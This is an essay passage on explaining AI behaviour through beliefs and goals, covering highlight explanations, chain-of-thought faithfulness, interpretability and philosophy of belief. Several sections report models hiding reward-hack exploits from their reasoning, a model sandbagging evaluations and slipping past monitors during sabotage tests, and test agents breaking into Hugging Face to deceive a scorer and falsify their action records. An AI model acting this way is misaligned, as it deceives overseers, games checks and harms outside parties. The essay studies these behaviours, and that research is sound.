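Some explanation methods leave out goals and beliefs and just mark the words or pixels that mattered to a decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that this doesn't avoid the problem, because people read intentions into the marks.

Some text classifiers have two components: a selector that highlights some of the words, and a predictor that classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the highlights as faithful explanations because the predictor provably received no other input. But engineers usually train both components on the same task, so the selector can determine the answer itself and pass on whatever words will lead the predictor to output it. A reader who sees the highlights will naturally suppose that the selector only summarised the text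 and that the predictor then determined the answer.

In one of their examples, a reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it was so short. The selector has learned that "Iran" tends to appear in negative reviews, so it classifies the review as negative and then highlights "disappointed". The predictor bases its prediction on that highlighted word, so the highlight meets the accepted definition of faithfulness. Yet changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would change the prediction to positive.

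Jacovi and Goldberg also tested whether highlights carry information that readers would never look for. They trained another program to guess a classifier's decisions from the pattern of highlighting, without the words. For news articles on four topics, the program was right 35 to 42 per cent of the time, depending on the classifier, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the predictors used the pattern, but it does mean that we can't assume they ignored it.

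They conclude that an explanation should be "aligned" as well as faithful, meaning that the system should work the way people will take it to work. Their remedy is to have the classifier first decide from the full text, then pick out words that lead to the same decision on their own. Readers can correctly take these words as evidence for a decision already made. But "disappointed" could also lead to the same decision on its own, and the reader would still not learn about "Iran".

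They reject the simpler remedy of choosing explanations that people find convincing, because a system that aims to convince its users will make its mistakes harder to spot.

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, extend the argument to other methods with the help of Malle's theory. They imagine a self-driving car that hits a wall. Debris on its camera made the software misread a 20 km/h sign as 50, so the car was going too fast when a hidden bump threw it off the road. Their full explanation has four parts:

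| Part | In the crash |
|---|---|
| What the system represented | The limit was 50 km/h. |
| What caused it to represent this | The sign, and debris on the camera |
| What affected only the outcome | The bump |
| A contrasting case | With a clean camera, the car would have read the sign correctly. |

People tend to fill in whatever an explanation omits, and they may do so wrongly. For example, a method might correctly report that an image classifier detected whiskers in a picture of a cat. A viewer will assume that the cat's whiskers triggered the detection, when it may have been blades of grass. She would then be surprised if the classifier detected whiskers in a picture of a lawn.

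Jacovi and colleagues recommend including all the relevant parts in an explanation and letting people ask follow-up questions. By their definition, an explanation succeeds if the listener's picture of the system doesn't conflict with anything else she sees it do. Faithfulness helps but isn't required. They think an explanation that people can read probably can't be completely faithful, and point out that people accept explanations from each other without any guarantee that they're correct.

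This standard is usable, but its value depends on how hard someone looks for conflicts. The passenger who thinks her car braked for a cyclist could ride in it for a year before she came across another metal sign and discovered her mistake, whereas an engineer could find it in an afternoon by testing the car with signs.

### The professor's hint

A language model can explain itself in fluent English without a self-model or highlights. Many models write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they answer or act. The answer need not depend on what this text says, even though the text often reads like someone thinking aloud, with sentences about what the model believes and wants to find out.

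*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes two early signs that a model's stated reasoning may not be what produced its answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that superficial cues in a prompt could sway a model's answer, and that the model would then write a chain of thought rationalising it. Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them. The models could still reach the right answer, so at least some of the text was unnecessary.

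Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a larger test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. One hint was that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A, and another put the answer in the file's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted answer when it was given the hint, the researchers concluded that it had relied on it, after adjusting for switches that would have happened by chance. They then checked whether the model's chain of thought acknowledged using the hint.

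Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. In a further experiment, the researchers trained models in six environments where choosing a particular wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to exploit this on over 99 per cent of prompts, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

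*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, so these tests can mislead researchers by looking for mentions. The objection is partly convincing, since Maria's colleagues aren't being dishonest when they don't mention her tyres.

But the experiment was designed so that the hint, unlike the tyres, changed the model's answer. Anyone who asks why the model chose A rather than C would want to know about the hint, and an explanation that leaves it out may contain nothing false and still fail to answer the question.

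Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models with pairs of ordinary questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Some models answered yes to both, with a plausible argument each time. The rate ranged from 13 per cent of pairs for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode. Models that reason at length still take illogical shortcuts without mentioning them.

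All these tests compare what a model writes in different conditions. Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank argued in 2024 that the tests therefore measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, and don't reveal how the model works inside.

### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked inside the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable approximation of the network, traced which internal features led to an answer, and checked the result by suppressing or strengthening features in the model itself.

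Researchers found that a language model used two parallel processes to add 36 and 59. One estimated the approximate sum, and the other used the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit must be 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens.

That is how schoolchildren learn to add, and the model had presumably learned to describe addition from text written by people. It had learned to do addition separately, during training, in whatever way worked. Its reply is a good justification, in Miller's sense, because it shows that 95 is correct, but it is a false explanation of how the model reached 95. Someone who believed it would expect the model's mistakes to come from forgetting to carry, when they would be more likely to come from a poor estimate of the total.

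In another test, the researchers gave the model a problem that involved the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't calculate, and suggested an answer. The model's written solution read like an ordinary calculation, but internally the model had worked backwards from the suggested answer to find a value for the cosine that would produce it.

Tracing of this sort is the best evidence available about faithfulness, but it is slow, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Addition is also much easier to trace than a motive. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that knowing which concepts are active in a network isn't enough to know its goals or beliefs. If researchers found that "collision" was active in a car's network, the car might be predicting a collision, supposing one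 for the sake of comparison, or aiming for one. As a long-term project, Chalmers proposes that researchers work towards "thought logging", a running record of all the relevant beliefs, goals and similar states in a system. Such a log would give a network roughly what a BDI agent already has.

### Reading a model's thoughts in 2026

A chain of thought can be useful even if it isn't a faithful account of everything that influenced the model. A supervisor may only need it to contain enough clues to reveal misconduct. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes research that distinguishes this property, called monitorability, from faithfulness. A model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves key factors out of its chain of thought, and models from different families vary widely in this respect.

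The most recent large release, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better than Sol at controlling its own chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's more detailed model card, which describes the decrease as "substantial".

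OpenAI stresses that most of this evidence comes from tests in which people instructed the model to hide things, and that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI found no sign that Astra conceals reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and takes this to mean that the model can probably evade monitors only on tasks that need little reasoning. That is plausible, since a model that needs to write out its steps to solve a problem can't easily leave them out. In a simulation based on over 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But Astra's chains of thought are less readable than Sol's, which makes this result less reassuring, because a monitor that relies on them will raise fewer flags either when a model behaves better or when it writes down less of what it is doing.

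OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading chains of thought. Gizmodo notes that in 2025 several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-authored a paper describing the chain of thought as a valuable but "fragile" means of oversight. Part of the worry is that Astra uses looped Transformers, networks that pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing anything. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies copying and extending the technique until models reason in steps that no human can read.

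### What did the agents want?

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that were supposed to be taking a hacking test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI trying to find out what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is probably the most ambitious attempt so far to explain AI agents' behaviour by their motives.

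The investigators concluded that the agents seemed to have broken in mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had found another way to produce the codes that would count as answers, but believed the scoring program would read the record of their actions and disqualify them for cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the codes would have worked.

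Folk psychology seems made for this kind of case. An observer who knew only that the agents wanted to pass, and that they already had codes that would pass, could not make sense of the attack until she added the false belief about the scorer.

METR had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought, and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. To estimate how common each motive was, the investigators took 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and had other AI agents label the motives in their transcripts, with several labels allowed per transcript. Apparently, 97 of the agents wanted access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 wanted a solution to their task or records of other attempts at it. Twenty-one wanted to help the other agents. When the labelling agents had to choose one main motive, they chose the scorer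 for about 60 and solutions or other agents' records for about 30.

The first two figures don't separate the motives well, because nearly every agent received both labels. The split between 60 and 30 is more useful but less reliable, and METR found the two motives hard to tell apart in many cases. The investigators didn't have time to check the labels carefully. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, which also ran about 5 per cent of the agents under investigation. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

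The hint experiments are a further reason for caution, since an agent's chain of thought may omit what caused its behaviour, but they probably overstate the problem here. A model can pick a letter in a multiple-choice test without writing anything down, but these agents worked for days, and their transcripts often ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). An agent has to write down a plan of that length to follow it. METR also found that many agents wanted to falsify the record of their actions but showed little interest in altering their chains of thought.

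The agents' behaviour also supports the inferred motive. Before the attack began, they had organised large joint projects to understand or deceive the scorer. Some also ran experiments for the group that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing. The motive is therefore fairly well supported for the group as a whole, but the evidence is much weaker for any single agent or for the exact proportions.

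The motive also leaves out what Malle would call the causal history of the agents' reasons. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents, which might explain why they were so ready to help. METR had agreed not to investigate how the behaviour arose in training. That history may matter more than the agents' motive to anyone who wants to prevent another attack.

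### People get their own reasons wrong

Human explanations would fail many of these tests too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. 40 per cent chose the pair on the far right and only 12 per cent the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, almost everyone denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own choices by working out what would plausibly cause such a choice, much as an onlooker would.

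Malle's theory suggests a defence of the shoppers. A woman who chose the last pair may have judged it the softest, and chosen it for that reason, without knowing that its position had affected her judgement. Her stated reason would then be true, even though she didn't know its causal history. A similar defence might work for some of the models that left out the professor's hint, if the hint led them to an argument for A and that argument settled the answer. It doesn't work for the model that claimed to have carried the 1.

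In an experiment published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 13 per cent of these trials, and the researchers called this failure to notice choice blindness. In the other trials with a swap, participants usually gave reasons, and some praised features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings, which can't have been why they chose the other face.

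In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues drew on such weaknesses to argue that people often hold algorithms to a double standard, demanding a degree of transparency that no judge or doctor could provide. A judge gives reasons for others to assess, and nobody asks her for a record of her neurons. They thought explanations at the level of Dennett's intentional stance should generally be enough for algorithms as well.

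Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022) that a double standard is justified in some situations, and applied their argument to automated transport. The white van illustrates why this seems right. A human driver may only be able to say "I thought the road was clear", and the court will have to work with that. If a car's software produces the same explanation, engineers still need to know what was wrong with the detector, because they can fix it and every other car with that software has the same fault.

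The evidence people can reasonably demand also depends on what is available. An engineer can run the same software a thousand times with the van painted a different colour. No one can do that with a driver, so it is fair to ask for the result only for the software.

It is partly true that the reasons people give deserve more trust because people are built alike. If a driver says she braked because she saw a cyclist, her passenger can expect her to brake for the next one, even in different light and on a different road, because his eyes work much as hers do. Her explanation may be vague or incomplete, but he can fill in the rest from his own experience and will usually be right. Filling in a network's explanation the same way can go badly wrong, as the whiskers in the grass show.

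But the same likeness makes shared mistakes hard to notice. The shopper's remark about softness sounds right to her friends because they would have said the same, and none of them would have thought of position either. Being alike helps people predict each other from the reasons they give, but it helps much less in finding out whether those reasons are true. To find that out, Nisbett and Wilson had to change something and see whether the choice changed with it, as Anthropic's researchers did with the hints.

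## Whether machines have beliefs and goals to report

When a driver says she went ahead because she thought the road was clear, people may doubt that this was her reason, but not that she has thoughts about roads. With a self-driving car, they can doubt both. The car's software might record that the road is clear, and that record might cause the car to go ahead, but "it believed the road was clear" would still be false if cars have no beliefs. Whether they do depends on what a belief is, and philosophers disagreed about that long before self-driving cars existed.

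### Three views of belief

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs and desires are real states inside the head. In his view, a psychological theory accepts that they exist if it describes states that meet three conditions. The states must have content, so that a belief can be true or false, and they must have causal powers. The generalisations of everyday psychology must also be largely true of them. One such generalisation is that someone who wants to get to work and thinks the bridge is closed will look for another way. By this standard, the car believed the road was clear only if something in its software meant that the road was clear, helped to make the car go ahead, and affected its other states more or less as a belief would.

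In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) argued that a system is a genuine believer if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour, and that it believes whatever the most predictive interpretation attributes to it. This standard doesn't directly require anything of the system's internal workings. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, takes Dennett to mean that an observer only treats a system as if it had beliefs, which is a weaker claim than the one Dennett made.

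By this standard, everything seems to have beliefs and goals. Anyone can predict what a lectern will do by supposing that it thinks it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because people already knew, without supposing this, that lecterns stay put.

Dennett's account seems to make belief depend on the observer, since a clever enough physicist could predict what people do without mentioning their minds. Dennett imagines Martians who can foresee every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares in General Motors, but who miss that he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. Dennett considers that pattern perfectly objective, although only the intentional stance reveals it. When someone's behaviour is too muddled for one interpretation to fit best, he accepts that there may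 be no fact about exactly what that person believes.

Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argued that folk psychology may be false even of people. He treated it as a theory with laws. For example, someone who wants a thing and believes an action will bring it about will take that action if she can, unless she has conflicting desires or prefers another strategy. Like any theory, it could be wrong, and he thought its record was poor. It explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory or how people catch a ball on the run. People once attributed anger to the wind and generosity to rivers, but they have since stopped applying folk psychology to most of nature. They still use it to explain human behaviour, but hardly any better than Sophocles did. Churchland expected neuroscience to replace it.

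Some of these complaints are unfair, since people mostly use folk psychology for everyday matters such as detours and dinner invitations. Churchland's point about learning is harder to dismiss. Folk psychology treats learning as acquiring beliefs, but infants have to learn how to form and store beliefs in the first place, and acquiring beliefs can't explain how they learn that. Trained networks raise a similar difficulty, since engineers don't add beliefs to them one at a time.

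### A thermostat, a BDI agent and a language model

None of the three was writing about language models, but their views suggest these verdicts:

| Machine | Fodor | Dennett | Churchland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, since it has too few states for the generalisations to apply | A few beliefs with very little content | No, any more than the wind is angry |
| BDI agent | Largely yes | Yes, for the tasks it handles | Possibly yes, because programmers built it to fit the theory |
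| Language model | Depends on what is inside it | Yes, where the predictions succeed | Probably not |

Dennett grants the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold, but says they have little meaning because the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Only its connection to a boiler makes its states about heat. He then imagines giving it an eye that can see people shivering, enough knowledge of geography to expect cold in Winnipeg in December, and the job of buying its own fuel. With each addition, it becomes harder to put the device to another use without rebuilding it, and more reasonable to say that it has beliefs about the temperature of this particular room. Dennett's standard therefore requires considerable internal complexity, though it doesn't specify what kind.

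A BDI agent comes close to meeting Fodor's conditions. It stores separate statements, which cause it to choose one plan over another, and its programmers wrote the central law of folk psychology into its procedure for choosing. Folk psychology could therefore be true of the agent even if, as Churchland suspected, it is false of people.

Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, warns that words such as "intention" mean less when applied to a BDI agent than they do in ordinary life. If Maria intends to bake a cake, her friends can predict that she will notice a shop selling cheap eggs, because people's plans affect what matters to them. A BDI agent with the same plan might ignore eggs until it reached the step that required them. A listener who hears "I intend to bake a cake" from such an agent will probably expect more of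 it than its programmers built in.

### Agents that keep their beliefs in a file

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that some systems built on language models, called language agents, already have beliefs and desires. These agents combine a model with files that record observations, goals and plans in ordinary sentences. The paper's main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues created in 2023. Each resident starts with a short biography. The program adds whatever the resident observes to a list of memories, then uses the model to identify the important and relevant ones, draw general conclusions from them, and write a plan for the day.

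One resident's biography included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The resident met everyone in town, invited them, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers to plan the party. It would be very hard to explain what these conversations had in common without mentioning the party.

On one popular view, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. Each state is defined in terms of the other, so an observer has to consider the whole pattern of behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the resident's behaviour fits these definitions. It also meets Dennett's standard, since the intentional stance makes good sense of it.

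Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss two views that are less favourable to the idea that machines have beliefs and desires. Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that believing something partly consists in being disposed to have certain conscious experiences, so a machine without consciousness could be only a borderline believer. On another view, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have come about. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that someone could act purely from duty and take no pleasure in it. They add that if intelligent aliens arrived, we could find out that the aliens had beliefs before knowing whether they were conscious.

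The files look much like a BDI agent's stored beliefs and goals. But a BDI agent can use a stored statement only as its program specifies, whereas a language model reading the resident's file may be influenced by something outside the file. Researchers could test this by deleting the sentence about the party. If the resident still organised one, perhaps because the model had learned from fiction that friendly neighbours throw parties, the file would be a poor guide to why the resident did so.

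### The case against

Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that people should not describe current language models as having beliefs or knowledge. A bare model predicts which words are likely to come next. If it completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", it has produced the words that tend to follow in human writing. It cannot check those words against the world, as a person who believes that Armstrong was first can do before changing her mind.

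Chalmers notes two replies. The first is that a model may need generally true beliefs about the world to predict words as well as possible. That reply is speculative without evidence from inside the model, because good predictions could come from many shallow habits. The second is that most models, after learning to predict text, go through further training that rewards true answers, though imperfectly. This shows that training can favour truth, which would make it more likely that a model has beliefs but doesn't prove it.

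Some people also object that language models make too many mistakes to have beliefs. Chalmers points out that people make mistakes too. If a model always gives the same wrong answer, that suggests a false belief, but if its answer changes with the wording of the question, it probably has no stable belief on the subject. Schwitzgebel calls the human version of this "in-between believing".

Shanahan's argument is mainly about the model, while Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's is about a system that contains one. A model without beliefs could be part of a system that has them, just as neurons without beliefs are part of a person. The objection about checking against the world is also much weaker for an agent that runs a piece of code, sees it fail and rewrites it. For such an agent, "it thought the file existed" describes an expectation that the agent corrected when the code failed.

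### The model or its character?

A language model asked to play a medieval astronomer will say that the Sun goes round the Earth. Out of character, it will say that the Earth goes round the Sun. The astronomer has a false belief in the sense that a fictional character like Hamlet has beliefs, but it is less clear what the model believes.

In Smallville, it is easier to separate the residents' beliefs from the model's. The same language model, GPT-3.5, wrote the plans for residents who had heard about the party and for those who hadn't. If the model had held the belief that there would be a party, all the residents would have had it. Particular residents held it because their files contained it and it guided what they did. Their knowledge of what happens at a party came from the model and didn't need to be in any file.

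Everyday chatbots also play a character, usually a helpful assistant whose manner comes from training and instructions. Suppose a company tells its model to play a travel agent who loves trains, and the agent tells a customer, "I think the train is your best option." This accurately reports the character's opinion, but if the model has information that the flight is cheaper and faster, the customer would rather hear that. The character's beliefs help her predict what the agent will say next, while the model's information would matter to anyone who gave the model a different role.

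Researchers sometimes define belief in a way that doesn't distinguish the two. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) follows Schwitzgebel's suggestion that a model believes a statement if it consistently affirms that statement, or others that agree with it, when people ask directly. By this definition, the astronomer and the assistant each have beliefs, and the model has only those that stay the same when its role changes.

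The paper also tested how accurate and logically coherent models' answers were. Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, made no difference to either in a small Mistral model. This weakly suggests that the model had its information before it had the assistant's character. But the researchers acknowledge that their multiple-choice questions may not capture everything about a model's beliefs.

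An explanation should report what guided the action, and one way to find that out is to change the machine's role. If the astronomer puts the Sun in the middle when plotting a spacecraft's course, his remark about the Sun was only part of the performance. If the travel agent stops recommending the train once its instructions no longer mention trains, the customer needed to be told about the instruction.

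### Reading beliefs off a network

Chalmers wants to settle such questions through propositional interpretability, which means inferring a system's attitudes to propositions from its internal workings. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that the road is clear. An attitude is the system's stance towards a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true, or supposing it for the sake of argument.

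For a chess program, the thought log that Chalmers proposes might record the goal of winning, a judgement with a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. A credence of 0.8 is a degree of belief of 80 per cent. A complete log would be impossible, because anyone who believes that it is raining also believes, in a sense, that it is raining or snowing, and so on without end. Chalmers therefore suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at the time, or the most significant ones. A better log would also connect each attitude to the earlier ones that led to it and to the mechanism responsible.

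The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out what he believed, wanted and meant. Nobody will ever know that much about a person, but engineers know nearly everything about a network's numbers. They lack a theory of which numbers amount to which beliefs. Chalmers thinks such a theory would probably combine two principles. One is that a state represents what it carries information about, as a smoke alarm's state carries information about smoke. The other is that a state represents what the system uses it to deal with.

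Current methods have found states in models that work partly like beliefs. Researchers located the part of a model that seems to store the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and altered it so that the model placed the tower in Rome. The altered model advised people to fly to Rome to see it. But when the researchers mentioned a tower in Rome and left the model to fill in the name, it did not answer "the Eiffel Tower", though a person with that belief surely would.

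In another experiment, researchers trained a network on the board game Othello. They then trained small programs, called probes, to read from the network's activity which pieces were on which squares, and the probes succeeded. When the researchers altered the activity to indicate a white piece on a square instead of a black one, the network's moves suited the altered board. This is about the strongest evidence there is for a machine belief, because the activity both carried information about the board and affected the network's moves.

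However, researchers need to know the right answers to train a probe, which is easy for a board game but difficult for most of what people ask language models about. Each probe also usually finds only the proposition that the researchers chose to look for.

Sparse auto-encoders, which are networks that re-describe a model's activity in terms of millions of features, only a few of them active at once, avoid this second problem. One built for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features. Just under half seemed to have a meaning people could understand, although Claude itself did the interpreting. Most of these features correspond to concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, rather than complete propositions.

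A thought log would have to distinguish goals from beliefs, which none of these methods does reliably. Chalmers expects the work to take decades and warns that a sophisticated system could find ways to evade a thought log.

### Testing for belief and goal-directedness

Researchers also need criteria for deciding whether a state they have found is a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The state should mostly track the truth, fit with the model's other beliefs, take the same form across different subjects, and affect what the model does. All four matter because a state can easily meet one criterion by accident. Many patterns in a large network will happen to be coherent without being beliefs.

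The internal state that encoded the Eiffel Tower's location affected the model's output but did not fit with its other answers. The Othello network did well on accuracy and use, but researchers couldn't test it for uniformity across subjects because it was trained only on Othello. Herrmann and Levinstein recognise that uniformity is also the most debatable criterion, because some accounts of belief require no inner representation.

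Goals are harder to test, since a machine may fail to reach a goal either because it isn't trying or because it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by comparing a model's performance with what its own abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

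In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring the blocks with an unreliable instrument. Suppose two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and a model that measured as carefully as it could would average 17 cm. If its towers actually average 16 cm, its goal-directedness is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5. The researchers estimated a model's ability by having it measure single blocks as a separate task.

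Most of the eight models scored below 1. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only a step towards building something, although they measured more carefully when it was the whole task. Telling them to try hard helped only somewhat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored so close to 1 that it's uncertain whether they fell short. These models are now well over a year old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The method is more useful, but it measures how fully a model pursues a goal that someone has given it and can't be used to find out what goal a model has.

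*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined tests of behaviour with probes. An agent running on OpenAI's small model GPT-OSS-20B had to cross a grid with walls to reach a goal square. As expected, it chose worse moves on larger and more cluttered grids, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no detectable difference. When it needed a key to open a door on the way, it succeeded every time.

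The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards it. An observer could say that the agent wanted the key, or that it falsely believed it would need it. Both explanations fit the moves, but they call for different remedies.

Probes could in principle help decide between such explanations. Arghal and colleagues recovered a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The agent's moves were broadly consistent with this map. The activity contained more information about the layout and moves further ahead before the model wrote out its reasoning, and more about the next move afterwards.

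This is reasonable evidence that the agent had something like beliefs about where it was. Showing that the agent used the map to steer would require an intervention like the one on the Othello network, such as moving the goal on the map and seeing whether the agent headed for the new location.

### Avoiding the question

Chalmers suggests that researchers who want to avoid arguments about minds can define looser versions of belief and desire, which he calls generalised propositional attitudes. In this sense, a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim for 70 without having a mind. *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) defends the related idea that concepts such as belief have meaning only within approximate theories, so demanding a definition that covers every conceivable case will destroy a useful concept.

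A passenger who hears that the car "thought the main road was closed" can use the information without a theory of belief. But she may also draw conclusions that hold for people and not for cars. For example, she may expect the car to mention the closure if she suggests taking that road, as a friend would. Chalmers expects any system with beliefs and desires to act in ways that it believes will get it what it wants, because that is part of what "belief" and "desire" mean. He doesn't expect such a system to share the rest of human psychology, so explaining a machine by its beliefs and desires is safe only if the listener knows which expectations to drop.

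Bridewell would rather change the machines. He argues that if people are going to expect a system to have intentions, engineers should build systems that do what intentions do in people. From philosophy and psychology he collected nine functions and properties of intentions, and he compared them informally with AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol:

| Aspect | What people expect of an intention | AlphaGo |
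|---|---|---|
| Planning | It stores a decision, commits the agent to a future action, and lets the agent coordinate with its later self | No |
| Action | The agent has the skill to carry it out and can report it clearly and truthfully | Partly |
| Control | It works at several levels of detail, guides and monitors the action, and can have a trigger | No |

AlphaGo could play brilliantly without most of these, as Bridewell acknowledges, because it chose each move afresh. A household robot that promised to empty the dishwasher after lunch would need more of them. It would have to remember the promise, avoid filling its afternoon with other jobs, notice when lunch was over, and try something else if the door jammed.

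Bridewell doesn't think engineers can list all the functions in advance. He recommends that they build a system that meets the current list, accept that it falls short of having intentions, work out what is missing, and start again. The advantage of this approach is that anyone who claims a system has intentions must specify which functions it performs, though the work may never end.

Many of today's language agents keep a written plan, check off its steps and revise it when something fails, so they already perform several of the planning and control functions. They meet the requirement of truthful reporting least reliably, as the experiments with hints showed. Bridewell also assumes that people will work better with machines that match their expectations, but nobody has tested this assumption in the way needed to support the 2017 proposal.

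### If the beliefs are only convenient

If Fodor's conditions are correct and most machines fail them, "It believed the road was clear" would be a convenient summary at best. This would harm some uses of explanation more than others.

People could still coordinate with machines. Bridewell notes that people usually carry out the intentions they announce, which is why others can plan around them. If a hospital robot announces that it will take the back lift, a nurse can keep the lift free. She needs the robot to go there or tell her if the plan changes, and it can do both without having an intention in Fodor's sense. But the announcement has to come from a plan that the robot will stick to. A summary of what it has usually done, such as the number from a policy graph, doesn't commit it to doing anything.

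If beliefs and goals are just a convenient summary of a machine's behaviour, they can only suggest where to start debugging. An engineer who hears that a robot "thought the corridor was blocked" would check the scanner. If she hears that it "didn't want to take the lift", she would check how the route planner scores the lift. If the robot's software contains a record of the corridor, she can find and correct it. But a trained network may contain nothing that corresponds to the belief, and she could waste days looking for it. Chalmers accepts that describing a system's algorithm will often predict its behaviour better than describing its beliefs. He values beliefs and goals because people can understand them and because they offer reasons, but reasons matter less to someone repairing a fault.

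If machines have no real beliefs or goals, holding the machine itself responsible would be the hardest use of these descriptions to justify. As Bridewell mentions, the law treats planned crimes, crimes committed in the heat of the moment, and harm done through negligence differently. These distinctions depend on what the person had in mind, so a description that only helps predict a car's behavior can't establish that the car meant to hit a van or that it made an honest mistake. People can still hold the car's makers responsible for a crash the makers could have foreseen, whatever the car believed.
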